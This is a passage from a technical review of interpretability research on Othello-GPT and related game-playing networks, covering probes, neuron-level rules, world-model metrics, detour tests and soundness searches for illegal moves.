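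None of the studies discussed here reports such a test. Nanda and colleagues, like the other researchers who edited boards, scored only the next prediction.

### What different methods would look like

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, worked out how to use a network's activations to distinguish between several state-tracking methods. They used a simpler problem in which each move rearranges a few objects and the network must give the new order after every move. The table shows what a probe should find after layer l for a sequence of T moves.

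| Method | What the layers do | Share of positions with a readable state |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Each layer applies one more move to the state | l/T |
| Parallel | A fixed number of layers computes every state at once | All, from some fixed layer |
| Associative | Each layer merges neighbouring blocks of moves, doubling their length | 2ˡ/T |
| Parity-associative | Early layers find whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, and merging supplies the rest | 2ˡ/T, but parity everywhere from an early layer |

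Probes show only where the state is readable, so the researchers also used prefix patching. They took two sequences that differ only in the first move and ran the network on one of them. At a chosen layer, they replaced the vectors for the first k moves with those from the other sequence, and checked whether the final answer changed to the other sequence's answer. Information about the first move travels towards the end by one position per layer in a sequential method, while the distance it has covered doubles with each layer in an associative method.

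The transformers, across several sizes and architectures, learned either the associative or the parity-associative method. Li, Guo and Andreas found no evidence of the fully parallel method or of move-by-move updating, even though a transformer can update move by move on short sequences.

This result may not carry over to Othello. Two rearrangements in a row amount to another rearrangement of the same objects, so a merged block of moves is as easy to store as a single move. Othello moves are harder to merge because the discs that a move flips depend on the board. Unlike Othello-GPT, the networks trained on rearrangements also received the correct state as a training target after every move.

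*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025) plotted a probe's accuracy for every layer and move number. At each layer, the decoded board was very accurate up to some point in the game and then became worse. This is roughly what we would expect if each additional layer let the model compute the board for longer games, but late boards also contain more discs to get wrong. Prefix patching could help separate the two explanations, though none of the Othello studies discussed here uses it.

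### From the move list to the board, layer by layer

Each layer has eight attention heads, which gather information from earlier moves in different ways. A feed-forward network of 2,048 neurons then processes the vector at each move separately. Each neuron measures how strongly a particular pattern is present in the vector and, if the pattern is strong enough, adds its own fixed vector.

The probes showed that the network needs only one round of attention to compute which squares are occupied. According to the note *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, the symbol for a move already marks its square as occupied, and some of the first-layer heads pass that mark on to later moves. Nanda and colleagues confirmed this from the network's weights. They passed the vector for each square's symbol through the first layer's heads and compared the result with the probe's direction for "empty"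 on that square. The average cosine similarity was −0.86, so the heads write something close to "not empty".

The network takes longer to work out colours. Nanda and colleagues found that some heads attend only to one player's moves and others only to the other player's, alternating at every turn. Maar reports that most heads in the network are of these two types and that their attention barely varies from game to game. Unless the network corrects for it, a fixed alternation would fail after a pass, when one player moves twice in a row. None of these studies tests what happens then.

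These heads seem to copy disc colours from earlier moves. In Maar's account, attention takes something like a weighted average of each disc's colour over the last ten or so moves, with more weight on recent moves and on moves that flipped the disc. In one of his examples, the early layers had the wrong colour for a disc after move 18. At move 19, attention recovered the right colour from the vector at move 16, where the disc had last flipped. A neuron in the second layer then registered that move 19 had flipped the disc again.

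To measure how much of the process this explains, Maar reduced the activations to a few directions (flipped, mine, yours and an average) and passed them through the attention layers. The resulting colours matched those from the full activations in 82% of cases, and in 77% with the "flipped" direction alone. He calls the account a rough approximation because the real attention layers do something more complicated.

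Maar's account does suggest a use for the flipped-disc features that Nanda and colleagues found. They were surprised that the network encodes which discs a move has just flipped, because flips are the difference between one board and the next, and a transformer cannot build a board by adding such differences one move at a time. If Maar is right, the network also uses the flips recorded at one move to compute the board at later moves.

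*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024) traced a similar process in a much smaller network, which the researchers trained themselves, with six layers and 1.2 million parameters. They used sparse autoencoders to break the output of every attention and feed-forward step into features. These features mostly described the latest move in the early layers, the board in the middle layers, and empty squares and legal moves in the last layer.

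They then followed one feature that described part of the board after the eighth move of a game, which White had played. It had three main sources:

- the vector at move 6, from which one head copied a disc that was already white;
- the vector at move 7, from which another head copied three black discs and relabelled them, because they had been the mover's own discs at move 7 and were now the opponent's;
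- the vector at move 8 itself, which already showed a disc that White had just flipped.

The flip came from the feed-forward step of the second layer. This step combined three features, one for each of the last three moves, which had placed a white, a black and a white disc in a line. When all three features were present, the network represented the middle disc as flipped. They contributed only a small part of the board feature's total strength, although most of the other contributing features had similar meanings. He and colleagues studied particular positions and do not claim that the circuit is general.

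Both accounts fall between updating a stored board and computing the board from scratch at each move. The network uses earlier boards, but they are rough ones from lower layers, and it combines several of them. An edit to the vector at a single move would therefore probably persist only in part, because the unedited vectors around it would still supply the old colour.

If the network works this way, it also violates the transition condition in the cases where that condition is informative. A state machine with a wrong board keeps the error until a move happens to remove it, whereas a network that uses the last ten moves can correct the error immediately. This makes the network's boards more accurate, but the board after a move then depends on earlier moves as well as on the board before it.

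### One neuron and its rule

Lin and colleagues asked how the network computes the disc colours. Their best guess is that it adds up many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board, rather than using a single procedure for flipping discs. They could not rule out that it also contains a more compact algorithm.

Their most detailed example comes from an accompanying note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*. The note labels rows with letters, so A4 is on the top edge, and B4, C4 and D4 are directly below it. In one game, the probe could not classify C4 as "mine" or "yours" after the first layer. After the second layer, it correctly classified C4 as "yours", meaning that the disc belonged to the player who had just moved.

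About 37% of that change in C4 came from a single neuron, number 421 in the second layer. Whenever this neuron is active, it pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". In this game, about 60% of its activity came from the disc a player had just placed on A4, so that move, acting through this neuron, explains between 20 and 25% of the change in C4. Two other neurons that also respond to A4 supplied much of the rest.

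As a rule about Othello, "a disc on A4 turns the column below it to the mover's colour" is often wrong, because the move may flip discs along the row or a diagonal instead. The note checked the neuron on 50 games:

- In 37 games, B4 and C4 both belonged to the mover after A4, and the neuron was active, as it should be.
- In six games, B4 or C4 was still empty, and the neuron stayed inactive.
- In seven games, B4 or C4 belonged to the opponent, and the neuron was active anyway, pushing the board in the wrong direction.

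The neuron's rule is therefore "if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, push B4, C4 and D4 towards 'yours'". The note also traced how the network checks whether B4 is occupied. If no earlier move was on B4, a first-layer neuron activates and suppresses neuron 421. Three first-layer heads switch the suppressing neuron off when B4 appears earlier in the move list. The note did not trace the check for C4. D4 needs no check because it is one of the four central squares, which always hold discs.

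The rule ignores the colours of B4 and C4, although the real rules of Othello depend on them. This is probably because the network has computed very few colours by the second layer, but has already computed which squares are occupied. If every square between the edge and the centre holds a disc, a move on the edge will often flip discs in that line, so the rule is a good guess given the information available at that layer.

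Later layers corrected the guess in all seven games where it was wrong, and the probe read the right colours by the fifth layer. In several games, neither colour was clearly ahead for a layer or two before that. Lin and colleagues found more widely that the decoded content of a square often changed back and forth over the first five layers, as it would if many fallible rules gave conflicting results.

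### From the board to the legal moves

The evidence for local rules is broader in the second half of the computation, where the network turns the board into legal moves. Lin and colleagues count 1,036 patterns that make a move legal, one for each possible combination of square, direction and number of flanked discs. They looked for neurons that are active exactly when the board contains at least one of a small group of patterns for a single square. Across 60,000 positions, 610 neurons matched such a group almost perfectly, with an F1 score above 0.99.

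The neurons in layers 5 to 7 covered 75.2% of the patterns at that standard. Coverage rose to 90.6% with a threshold of 0.9 and neurons for more than one move included. The true coverage may be higher, because a direct count gives 1,036 patterns only if it includes the four central squares, where no one can ever move. Without those squares, there are 960 patterns. If the percentages use the larger total, the neurons cover about 81% and 98% of the patterns that can occur.

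Neurons can cover a pattern without being needed for it. When Lin and colleagues switched off these neurons in layers 4 to 7, the probability of the corresponding move fell by only 1.5% on average. Switching them off in the last layer raised it by 15%, so the neurons in that layer lower the probability of legal moves. Lin and colleagues suggest that the last layer evens out the probabilities, since training on random games rewards treating all legal moves as equally likely.

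In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh and colleagues automated the search by fitting a decision tree to every neuron. Each tree predicts its neuron's activity from up to four yes-or-no tests of the position. The tests can cover the content of any square, the latest move and the discs it flipped. Each path through the tree that ends in high activity gives a rule such as "this square is empty, the next one along the diagonal is yours, and the one after that is mine".

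In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%). When Singh and colleagues replaced such neurons with their trees throughout whole layers, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they removed the neurons instead, accuracy dropped sharply, especially in the sixth and seventh layers.

A more specific experiment tested whether the neurons do what their trees describe. For each of the 60 playable squares, the experiment used one pattern that makes the square legal and switched off the neurons whose trees respond to it. It did this in positions where that pattern was present and in control positions where a different pattern made the same square legal. Results were weaker for the 12 squares around the centre, so the table also shows the other 48 separately.

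| Effect on the square's probability | Matching pattern, 60 squares | Control pattern, 60 squares | Matching pattern, 48 squares | Control pattern, 48 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Falls below 10% of its original value | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Falls below 1% of its original value | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.8% |

The effect is about two to ten times as large for the matching pattern, depending on the measure, so the neurons contribute to the moves that their trees describe. But even outside the centre, the square kept at least a tenth of its probability in about two thirds of cases, so the network must have other ways of recognising the same legal move. Singh and colleagues draw the same conclusion.

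None of this tests a transition, because the trees receive the current board as input. An accurate tree for a legality neuron shows how the network gets from the board to the legal moves, which the output condition covers. The trees describe fewer neurons well in earlier layers, where the network builds its representation of the board. A tree with four questions also can't express a rule with five conditions, and rules for flipping long lines of discs need at least five.

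Maar tested local rules for flips directly, and the test failed. He had found neurons that each seemed to detect one specific flip, such as a disc on D3 (row D, column 3) turning because of a move further along its diagonal. He listed such rules and assigned neurons to each by comparing their activity when the rule applied and when it did not. Then, for each move, he replaced the activity of every other neuron in the layer with its average. If the chosen neurons were responsible for the flips, the layer should still have registered most of them. It did no better than when he averaged out all the neurons, except in later layers, where he had assigned so many neurons to the rules that much of the layer was still intact.

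Maar considers this mild evidence against the idea that single neurons carry out interpretable rules. He adds that he tested only one kind of rule and might have made a programming error. The result counts most clearly against the version of the idea in which each flip has a few dedicated neurons. For neuron 421, the best-understood rule supplied less than a quarter of the change in one disc. If most flips depend on many such partial contributions, keeping only the neurons that match the exact rule would remove most of what the network uses.

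### Illegal moves and the length of a step

Cao and colleagues studied what happens in the activations when a move breaks the rules. They first let the random-play network generate 1,000 games by sampling its own moves, and 115 of these games contained an illegal move. According to the paper's appendix, their figure of 7.1% at move 58 is the cumulative probability that at least one move up to that point is illegal, 1 − Π(1 − p_t), where p_t is the probability of an illegal move at step t. An average risk of about 0.13% per move would produce this figure. The cumulative probability stays below the 11.5% of games that contained an illegal move, partly because the calculation drops each game after its first illegal move.

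Next, they took legal games and replaced one move with an illegal one, which fell on an occupied square, flanked nothing, or would have been legal for the other player. A linear probe on the activations at that move distinguished legal from illegal moves with an AUROC of 0.94. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen illegal move scores higher than a randomly chosen legal one, so 0.5 is chance. A second probe, which also had to identify the broken rule, was right 78% of the time. It was least accurate for moves onto occupied squares, which is surprising because occupancy is the easiest part of the board to decode.

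Those probes learned from labelled examples. Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needs no examples of illegal moves, based on how far the activations travel from one move to the next:

d_t = ‖z_t − z_{t−1}‖.

z_t is the vector after the sixth layer at move t. They compared each step with the usual length at that point in legal games, and flagged a move if the steps over the next few moves were unusually short compared with those just before. The AUROC was about 0.68 overall, 0.76 for moves that flank nothing and 0.60 for moves to occupied squares. They also tried eight kinds of sparse autoencoder, and measuring the steps in the features of one of them raised the overall AUROC to about 0.75.

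The detector still flagged 37% of the legal moves used for comparison at the threshold Cao and colleagues chose for the original activations. They present the link between step length and illegal moves as a correlation and leave its cause to later work. Even a perfect detector would not show that the network updates its board correctly, because step length measures how far the activations moved, and the transition condition specifies which board they should have moved to. The rules give no next board for an illegal move, only the reject state.

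### An implementation of the rules or a substitute for them

A network that contains local rules could still implement a state machine, because the factored machine for Othello is itself a long list of local rules, with cases for every square and every line that runs through it. A commenter on the post by Lin and colleagues points out that an ordinary program for checking legal moves also runs as a long series of local checks. If a computer performed all the checks at once, an observer might see only unrelated computations. On this view, the rules could be a parallel algorithm, provided that some short description generates the whole list.

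This could be checked in the weights. Rotations and reflections of the board map A4 to seven other edge squares, and the rules of Othello are the same for all eight. If the network's rules all follow from a short description, each of the seven should have a counterpart to neuron 421, with the same conditions and the same mistakes. If the network learned the rules one by one, some counterparts may be missing or take a different form. None of these studies reports such a comparison.

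Neuron 421's rule supports the case for a substitute because it is not one of the rules of Othello. It was wrong in seven of the 44 games in which the neuron was active. A correct update rule for C4 would depend on the colours along the line, as the machine's does, but this one relies on what is usually true when the squares are occupied. Lin and colleagues suggest that the network's rare illegal predictions may come from unusual positions where its rules work poorly, but they did not examine those errors.

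A network can compute U exactly even if no single part of it does. If enough other rules outweigh neuron 421 whenever it is wrong, the combined output is the correct transition for every legal position. If they outweigh it only in the kinds of position that random games usually produce, the network has a substitute for U that fails elsewhere. Average accuracy can't distinguish these cases, because a substitute can also score 99% on familiar positions.

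Li, Guo and Andreas found that training can lead to either kind of solution. Their networks that relied on parity used it to get a partial answer quickly, then used a fragile method for the rest. Which solution a network learned sometimes made a large difference on long sequences. This depended largely on chance, although a suitable intermediate training task could steer it. Most of the detailed work on Othello-GPT examines one trained network, so another training run might produce a cleaner set of rules or a worse one.

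For that one network, the evidence favours a substitute for the rules, but not decisively. The illegal moves in sampled games are weak evidence, because a network that ranks every legal move above every illegal one would still occasionally sample an illegal move. The decline in board accuracy towards the end of the game is stronger evidence, because a machine that applied the rules exactly would be as accurate at move 55 as at move 5.

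He and colleagues suggest a more specific way that updates to the board could break the rules. Attention may inevitably bring in outdated boards from earlier moves. Newer information usually outweighs them, but the old colours may sometimes override it. If so, errors should be most common on discs that have changed colour several times in the last few moves. To test this, a researcher could construct legal games with many such discs.

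## Comparing continuations from the same and from different positions

If old boards sometimes override newer information inside a network, as He and colleagues suspect, its predictions could depend on the order of moves that led to a position. Researchers can check this from the network's output, without a probe or an intervention. They give the network two move orders that reach the same position and compare the moves it allows next and for the rest of the game. They can also give it two different positions and check that it allows different continuations.

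### Why legal next moves are a weak test

Vafa and colleagues use the stacking game described earlier to show the weakness of simpler tests. With seven columns that each hold up to 1,000 discs, a model that ignores the grid looks almost perfect if researchers check only its next move. A column is closed only when it is full, which is one of its 1,001 possible counts, so every column is a legal move in (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3%, of states.

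A test that checks only the next move may fail to distinguish states that share most of their continuations. In one example, two grids allow the same next moves. The shortest continuation that is legal from only one of the grids has four moves, and about 8.8 × 10²⁷ continuations of 29 moves are legal from both. The Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees that some continuation separates any two states of the smallest machine, but that continuation may be longer than one move.

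### The boundary between two states

The metrics of Vafa and colleagues concentrate on the continuations that do separate states. Let L(q) be the set of non-empty move lists that are legal from state q, and let M(s) be the set of non-empty lists that the network allows after prefix s, one move at a time. For two states q₁ and q₂:

- The interior is the set of lists that are legal from both, L(q₁) ∩ L(q₂).
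- The boundary T(q₁, q₂) is the set of lists that are legal from q₁ but not from q₂, and that stop at the first move where the two states differ. Every shorter beginning of such a list lies in the interior.

The network has a boundary of its own. If prefix s₁ leads to q₁ and s₂ leads to q₂, then N(s₁, s₂) is the set of lists that the network allows after s₁ but not after s₂, again stopping at the first difference. Two fractions compare this boundary with the true one. Writing X \ Y for the lists that are in X but not in Y, they are

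recall = |T(q₁, q₂) ∩ (M(s₁) \ M(s₂))| / |T(q₁, q₂)|

precision = |N(s₁, s₂) ∩ (L(q₁) \ L(q₂))| / |N(s₁, s₂)|.

Recall is the share of the true differences that the network reproduces. Precision is the share of the network's differences that are real.

Compression precision applies the second formula to two prefixes that reach the same state. There is no true difference between them, so the score is 0 if the network distinguishes them in any way, and Vafa and colleagues set it to 1 if the network does not. Distinction precision and distinction recall apply the formulas to prefixes that reach different states. All three scores are averages over many sampled pairs.

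### The nine-state game by hand

In the game with two columns of height two, the prefix "2" leads to the state (0, 1) and the prefix "1" leads to (1, 0). The first state has room for two more discs in column 1 and one in column 2, and the second has the reverse. If we write move lists without commas, the interior is {1, 2, 12, 21} and the boundary is {11, 121, 211}. Each boundary list ends by adding its second disc to column 1, which is legal only from (0, 1). The list 112 is also legal only from (0, 1), but it isn't in the boundary because its first two moves, 11, already distinguish the two states.

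A model that always allows both columns accepts the same continuations after every prefix. It therefore passes every compression test, but M(s₁) \ M(s₂) is empty, so its distinction recall is 0.

A model that never plays the same column twice in a row can generate only the games 1212 and 2121. Both are legal, so a check of its own games would find no errors. After "2" it allows 1, 12 and 121, and after "1" it allows 2, 21 and 212. It gets only 121 right of the three lists in the true boundary, so its recall is one third. Its own boundary is {1}, but column 1 is open in both states, so its precision is 0. It also fails the compression test on "1, 2" and "2, 1", which both lead to (1, 1), because it allows only column 1 after the first and only column 2 after the second.

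| Model | Compression precision ("1, 2" and "2, 1") | Distinction precision ("2" and "1") | Distinction recall ("2" and "1") |
|---|---|---|---|
| True state machine | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always allows both columns | 1 | undefined (0/0) | 0 |
| Never repeats a column | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

Compression measures only whether the network allows the same moves after both prefixes. A network that allowed the same illegal moves after both would still pass, so the score means little without the two distinction scores.

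### How the two versions of Othello-GPT scored

An Othello game has too many possible continuations to list, so Vafa and colleagues sampled them. For the compression test, they generated 1,000 random games, picked a board that at least two games had visited, and took two prefixes that led to it. They had the network complete the game 30 times from the first prefix, using only moves with a probability above 1%. The pair passed if every move in all 30 continuations also had a probability above 1% when the continuation followed the second prefix.

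The distinction tests compared two different boards from games of the same length. They used 30 continuations sampled from the network to estimate its boundary and 30 random legal continuations to estimate the true one. Each test used 1,000 samples.

| Network | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship Othello-GPT | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
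| Random-play Othello-GPT | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The version trained on random play comes close to the true machine on all three scores. The version trained on championship games almost never treats two move sequences that lead to the same board alike, and reproduces only about a quarter of the true differences.

The Manhattan network trained on random walks had similarly high distinction scores (0.99 and 1.00), but its compression score was only 0.50. It scored 100% when the test compared just the next turn, so the failure appeared only in longer continuations.

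### Forcing the network off its own path

Vafa and colleagues also tested both versions of Othello-GPT with detours. The network plays a game, but each move it proposes has a fixed probability of being replaced by a different legal move. A random detour is a legal move chosen at random, and an adversarial detour is the legal move that the network ranked lowest. The table shows the percentage of games in which the network made no illegal move.

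| Chance of a detour per move | Championship, random | Championship, adversarial | Random-play, random | Random-play, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1% | 66 | 70 | 99 | 98 |
| 10% | 5 | 1 | 97 | 99 |
| 25% | 1 | 1 | 97 | 96 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 99 | 97 |

Judging by the standard errors, each entry covers about 100 games, so differences of a few points mean little. The championship version's drop is far larger. At a 1% chance per move, about 45% of 60-move games contain at least one detour, and 34% of the games failed, so roughly three quarters of the games with a detour must have ended in an illegal move.

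The perfect score without detours is more surprising. On real tournament games, the championship version's top-ranked move was illegal 5.17% of the time. If errors at that rate were independent, only about 4% of games would be free of them. The network probably stays in familiar positions when it plays moves it ranks highly. If it always plays its top-ranked move, as in the street version of the test, it also produces only a handful of different games. With a 10% detour rate, 5% of games survive, which is much closer to the 4% predicted from its error rate on tournament games.

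The adversarial detours did little more damage than the random ones. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* reports the same for chess networks and suggests that a network's least likely legal moves are mostly random for that network. The section "Searching for legal games that force an illegal move" covers stronger attacks.

### Which positions the compression test covers

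Two random games rarely reach the same board, so the boards in the compression test must come mostly from early in the game. Three entries in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) give exact counts that show how early. *Number of possible Reversi games at the end of the n-th ply* (Brobecker, 2006) counts the legal move lists of each length (a ply is one player's move, and Reversi is an older name for Othello). *Number of different Othello positions at the end of the n-th ply* counts the boards those lists lead to, and *Number of Othello positions with unique realization* counts the boards that only one move order can reach. Subtracting the third count from the second gives the number of boards that a compression test could use.

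The last column estimates how many pairs among 1,000 random games share a board. It divides the total number of pairs, 499,500, by the number of boards. Random games reach some boards more often than others, so the true figures will be somewhat higher.

| Moves played | Legal move lists | Different boards | Boards with two or more move orders | Expected pairs sharing a board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
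| 3 | 56 | 54 | 2 | 9,250 |
| 5 | 1,396 | 1,288 | 96 | 388 |
| 6 | 8,200 | 7,092 | 932 | 70 |
| 7 | 55,092 | 42,614 | 9,270 | 12 |
| 8 | 390,216 | 269,352 | 77,972 | 2 |
| 9 | 3,005,288 | 1,743,560 | 671,328 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 24,571,056 | 11,922,442 | 5,505,842 | 0.04 |

By move 9, games almost never share a board. Many of the earlier pairs can't be used for the comparison either, because both games played the same moves in the same order, and a network gives the same output for identical inputs. After three moves, only two boards can be reached by more than one order of moves. One is the board from the first section, which both "D3, C3, C4" and "C4, C3, D3" reach, and the other is the same pattern rotated by half a turn.

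If all move lists of a given length were equally likely, 1,000 games would reach only about 60 boards by two different move orders. Nearly half of these would come after move 5, and hardly any after move 8. Unless the researchers generated new games for each sample, their 1,000 samples must have used the same few boards many times. In that case, the standard error of 0.00 is weak evidence of how the network would do on other boards.

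The continuations run to the end of the game, so the test also covers late positions, but only in a limited way. Even at move 50, the two inputs differ only in the order of the first few moves. If the network works out disc colours mainly from the last ten or so moves, as Maar suggests, it would have almost the same evidence after both prefixes. It could then pass without being able to match late positions reached through very different move sequences.

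Othello also makes the test easier because discs never leave the board, so two prefixes that lead to the same board must contain the same moves in a different order. A network that ignored move order would score 1 on compression, although it would often get the colours wrong.

The distinction tests are meant to catch such a network, but they can miss it because two random games of the same length usually occupy different squares. The network can often tell them apart by occupancy, the easiest part of the board to compute. A harder distinction test would pair boards with the same occupied squares but different colours. For a harder compression test, a program could take positions from around move 40 and search for other legal orders of the same moves that end on the same board. A network that passed both tests would have matched identical boards and separated different ones where the colours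 matter most.

### What counts as an allowed move

The scores also depend on the 1% threshold. Vafa and colleagues varied it for the street networks but not for Othello. The table gives their results for the model trained on random walks. These runs have larger standard errors than the main ones, which may explain why compression at 1% is 0.46 here and 0.50 above.

| Threshold | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
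|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01% | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.0001% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

The compression score can take almost any value, depending on the threshold. At a very low threshold, the network allows nearly every turn after every prefix, so prefixes that lead to the same state almost always allow the same continuations, but so do most prefixes that lead to different states. Vafa and colleagues point out that no threshold gives high scores on all three measures, and they reached the same conclusion when they accepted the network's top few moves instead of using a fixed probability. The finding that this network lacks a true map is therefore more secure than the figure of 0.50.

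For the random-play version of Othello-GPT, the threshold matters less, because an ideal network would give every legal move at least 3%. Thirty continuations from move 5 contain up to 1,650 moves. If mismatches are independent, the network can have only about one per 80,000 moves to pass 98% of the time. But the test still misses some errors, because it ignores illegal moves with probabilities below the 1% threshold.

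The championship version is at a disadvantage because human players avoid most bad moves. Suppose the network gives a weak but legal move a probability of 1.1% after one move order and 0.9% after another. The pair fails because only one of these is above the threshold, even though the prediction has hardly changed. If one in 200 moves crossed the threshold in this way, a pair would pass less than 0.03% of the time. A network can therefore have a compression score of 0.00 even if its predictions are nearly the same after both prefixes.

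Its recall of 0.27 has a similar problem. The true boundary comes from random legal continuations, which contain many moves that no tournament player would choose. A network that perfectly represented the rules and predicted human play would give those moves less than 1% probability, so the test would count them as forbidden.

The detour test avoids this difficulty because a network fails only when it plays an illegal move. The test therefore gives better evidence that the championship version doesn't track the state reliably.

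### Training on new labels for old boards

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested something different: whether a network that has learned to predict moves treats the board as the natural unit when it learns a new task. They call the method an inductive bias probe. (Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to generalise in one way and not another.) For Othello, it works as follows:

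1. Give every board a random label, 0 or 1, so that all prefixes leading to the same board have the same label.
2. Train the network a little further on 100 labelled prefixes.
3. Record its predictions for prefixes it has not seen labels for.
4. Repeat this with 100 different sets of labels, starting from the original network each time.

A network that generalises by board should make the same prediction for two prefixes that reach the same board. Across many sets of labels, its predictions for different boards should agree no more often than chance. The paper scores the first property as R-IB (respecting the state) and the second as D-IB (distinguishing states). Both scores are 1 for a perfect result and 0 for an uninformative one.

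The researchers trained five kinds of network on 20 million Othello games, and each kind's top-ranked move was legal at least 99% of the time. They compared these networks with others that started the new task from random weights.

| Network | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, trained on moves | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, trained on moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
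| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

Learning to predict moves made the four recurrent and state-space networks treat the same board more consistently, but it didn't help the transformer. It also made all five models worse at distinguishing different boards.

The researchers suggest that the networks group boards by their legal next moves instead of by their full contents. To test this, they calculated D-IB separately for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and pairs with different legal moves. The transformer scored 0.458 when the legal moves were the same and 0.625 when they differed. The other networks showed gaps in the same direction, so the networks treat boards with the same legal moves as more alike.

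However, this tendency explains very little of the low overall score. A network that grouped boards purely by their legal moves would score 0 on the first kind of pair and 1 on the second. The transformer scores 0.625 on the second kind, which is far below 1 and almost identical to its overall D-IB of 0.624. Since the overall score is a weighted average of the two, pairs with the same legal moves can make up only about 1% of the total, and most of the confusion is between boards whose legal moves differ.

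The task also gives unrelated labels to two boards that differ in one disc. A network that stores the board square by square would naturally predict similar labels for similar boards, which would lower its D-IB even if it stored every board perfectly. Boards with the same legal moves probably also have more discs in common, which could produce some of the gap.

An imperfect R-IB is similarly ambiguous, because the activations may contain the exact board along with traces of the move order, and further training can draw on either. The five conditions for a faithful extraction allow a network to keep these traces as long as its predicted moves don't depend on them.

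The scores also depend on the amount of new training. With ten labelled examples instead of 100, the transformer scored 0.862 on R-IB and 0.363 on D-IB, and with 500 examples it scored 0.578 and 0.853. All the prefixes came from 210 ten-move openings that contain the same moves in different orders. The researchers chose them so that a network couldn't succeed just by recognising which squares had been played. This design is more careful than that of the 2024 compression test, but the result covers only a small part of the opening.

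Learning to predict moves helped a great deal on new tasks with a simpler relation to the board. When the task was to say which colour had more discs, a transformer that had first learned to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. This fits better with the view that the network makes the board available without treating each board as a separate state than with the view that it has no usable board.

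In another experiment, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a Mamba network to output the whole board. Even when the predicted board was wrong, its legal moves often matched those on the true board. This agrees with the earlier finding that networks less reliably encode discs that don't affect the next move.

### Scoring a predicted position by what can follow

Legal continuations can also measure how serious an error in a predicted position is. Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking World States with Language Models*, point out that a chess position with a missing king still has more than 98% of its squares right, although no normal game can continue from it. They therefore score a predicted state S̃ against the true state S by playing random legal moves:

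- Precision pₘ is the probability that a random continuation of m moves from S̃ is also legal from S.
- Recall rₘ is the probability that a random continuation of m moves from S is also legal from S̃.

If each further move has the same probability p of being legal in the other position, then the probability that all m moves are legal is pₘ = pᵐ, which shrinks quickly with depth. Estimating pₘ directly soon requires a huge number of samples, because almost every continuation fails. The researchers instead estimate the probability that each move is legal, given that all earlier ones were, and multiply these estimates. Under this simplified model, the number of samples needed then grows with the square of the depth instead of exponentially.

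In a test of the method on GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model that OpenAI released in 2024, the model was given the opening moves of 10,000 human games from Lichess, cut to lengths between 5 and 50 moves, and asked to write out the resulting position. At a depth of four moves, average precision fell from about 0.6 for the shortest games to 0.015 for the longest. If errors were spread evenly over the four moves, a random move from the predicted position would be legal in the true one about 88% of the time for the shortest games and about 35% for the longest.

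The score also measures something different from the number of wrong characters in the written position. Over all games, the two measures ranked the predictions similarly (rank correlation 0.69), but they agreed less as the games got longer and the predictions got worse.

These results concern positions that a model writes down when prompted, so they don't show what its activations contain. Harang and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt's wording can change the answer considerably, and that a failure may come from formatting.

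A fixed depth can also miss errors. In the chess example with the knights and kings, the two states differ only in castling rights, and the shortest continuation that separates them has five moves. A model that confused them would score 1 on both precision and recall at a depth of four. If it wrongly predicted that castling rights were gone, its precision would stay at 1 at any depth, because every move that is legal without those rights is also legal with them. Its recall would fall only slightly, since few random continuations include castling.

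Walker and Lyons consider scoring by continuations indirect. Their exact-state accuracy would catch the castling error immediately, though it also penalises a wrong move number.

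## Searching for legal games that force an illegal move

Scores averaged over sampled games can miss an error that appears only in rare positions, such as castling with a king that has moved away and come back. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, András Balogh and Márk Jelasity search for such errors. They have a program play chess against a network, using only legal moves chosen to provoke an illegal reply.

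### Soundness

The search tests a property called soundness. Let W(s) be the set of legal moves after prefix s, and m(s) the single move that the network chooses, normally the one it ranks first. The network is sound if

m(s) ∈ W(s) for every legal prefix s that has a legal continuation.

A faithful extraction requires much more than soundness. In the nine-state game, a model that fills column 1 and then column 2 is sound, although it only needs to track whether column 1 has room. But a network that meets the five conditions must be sound, because it allows exactly the legal moves after every legal prefix, which makes its top-ranked move legal. A single illegal top-ranked move after a legal prefix therefore rules out a faithful extraction over all legal games, whatever decoder the researchers use.

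Balogh and Jelasity test soundness instead of full equality with the game partly because of two theoretical results. Gold proved in 1967 that a learner who sees only valid examples can't be sure of learning exactly the right language, even if a finite state machine accepts it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed in 2024 that, under reasonable assumptions, such a learner can eventually generate only valid strings, though perhaps not all of them.

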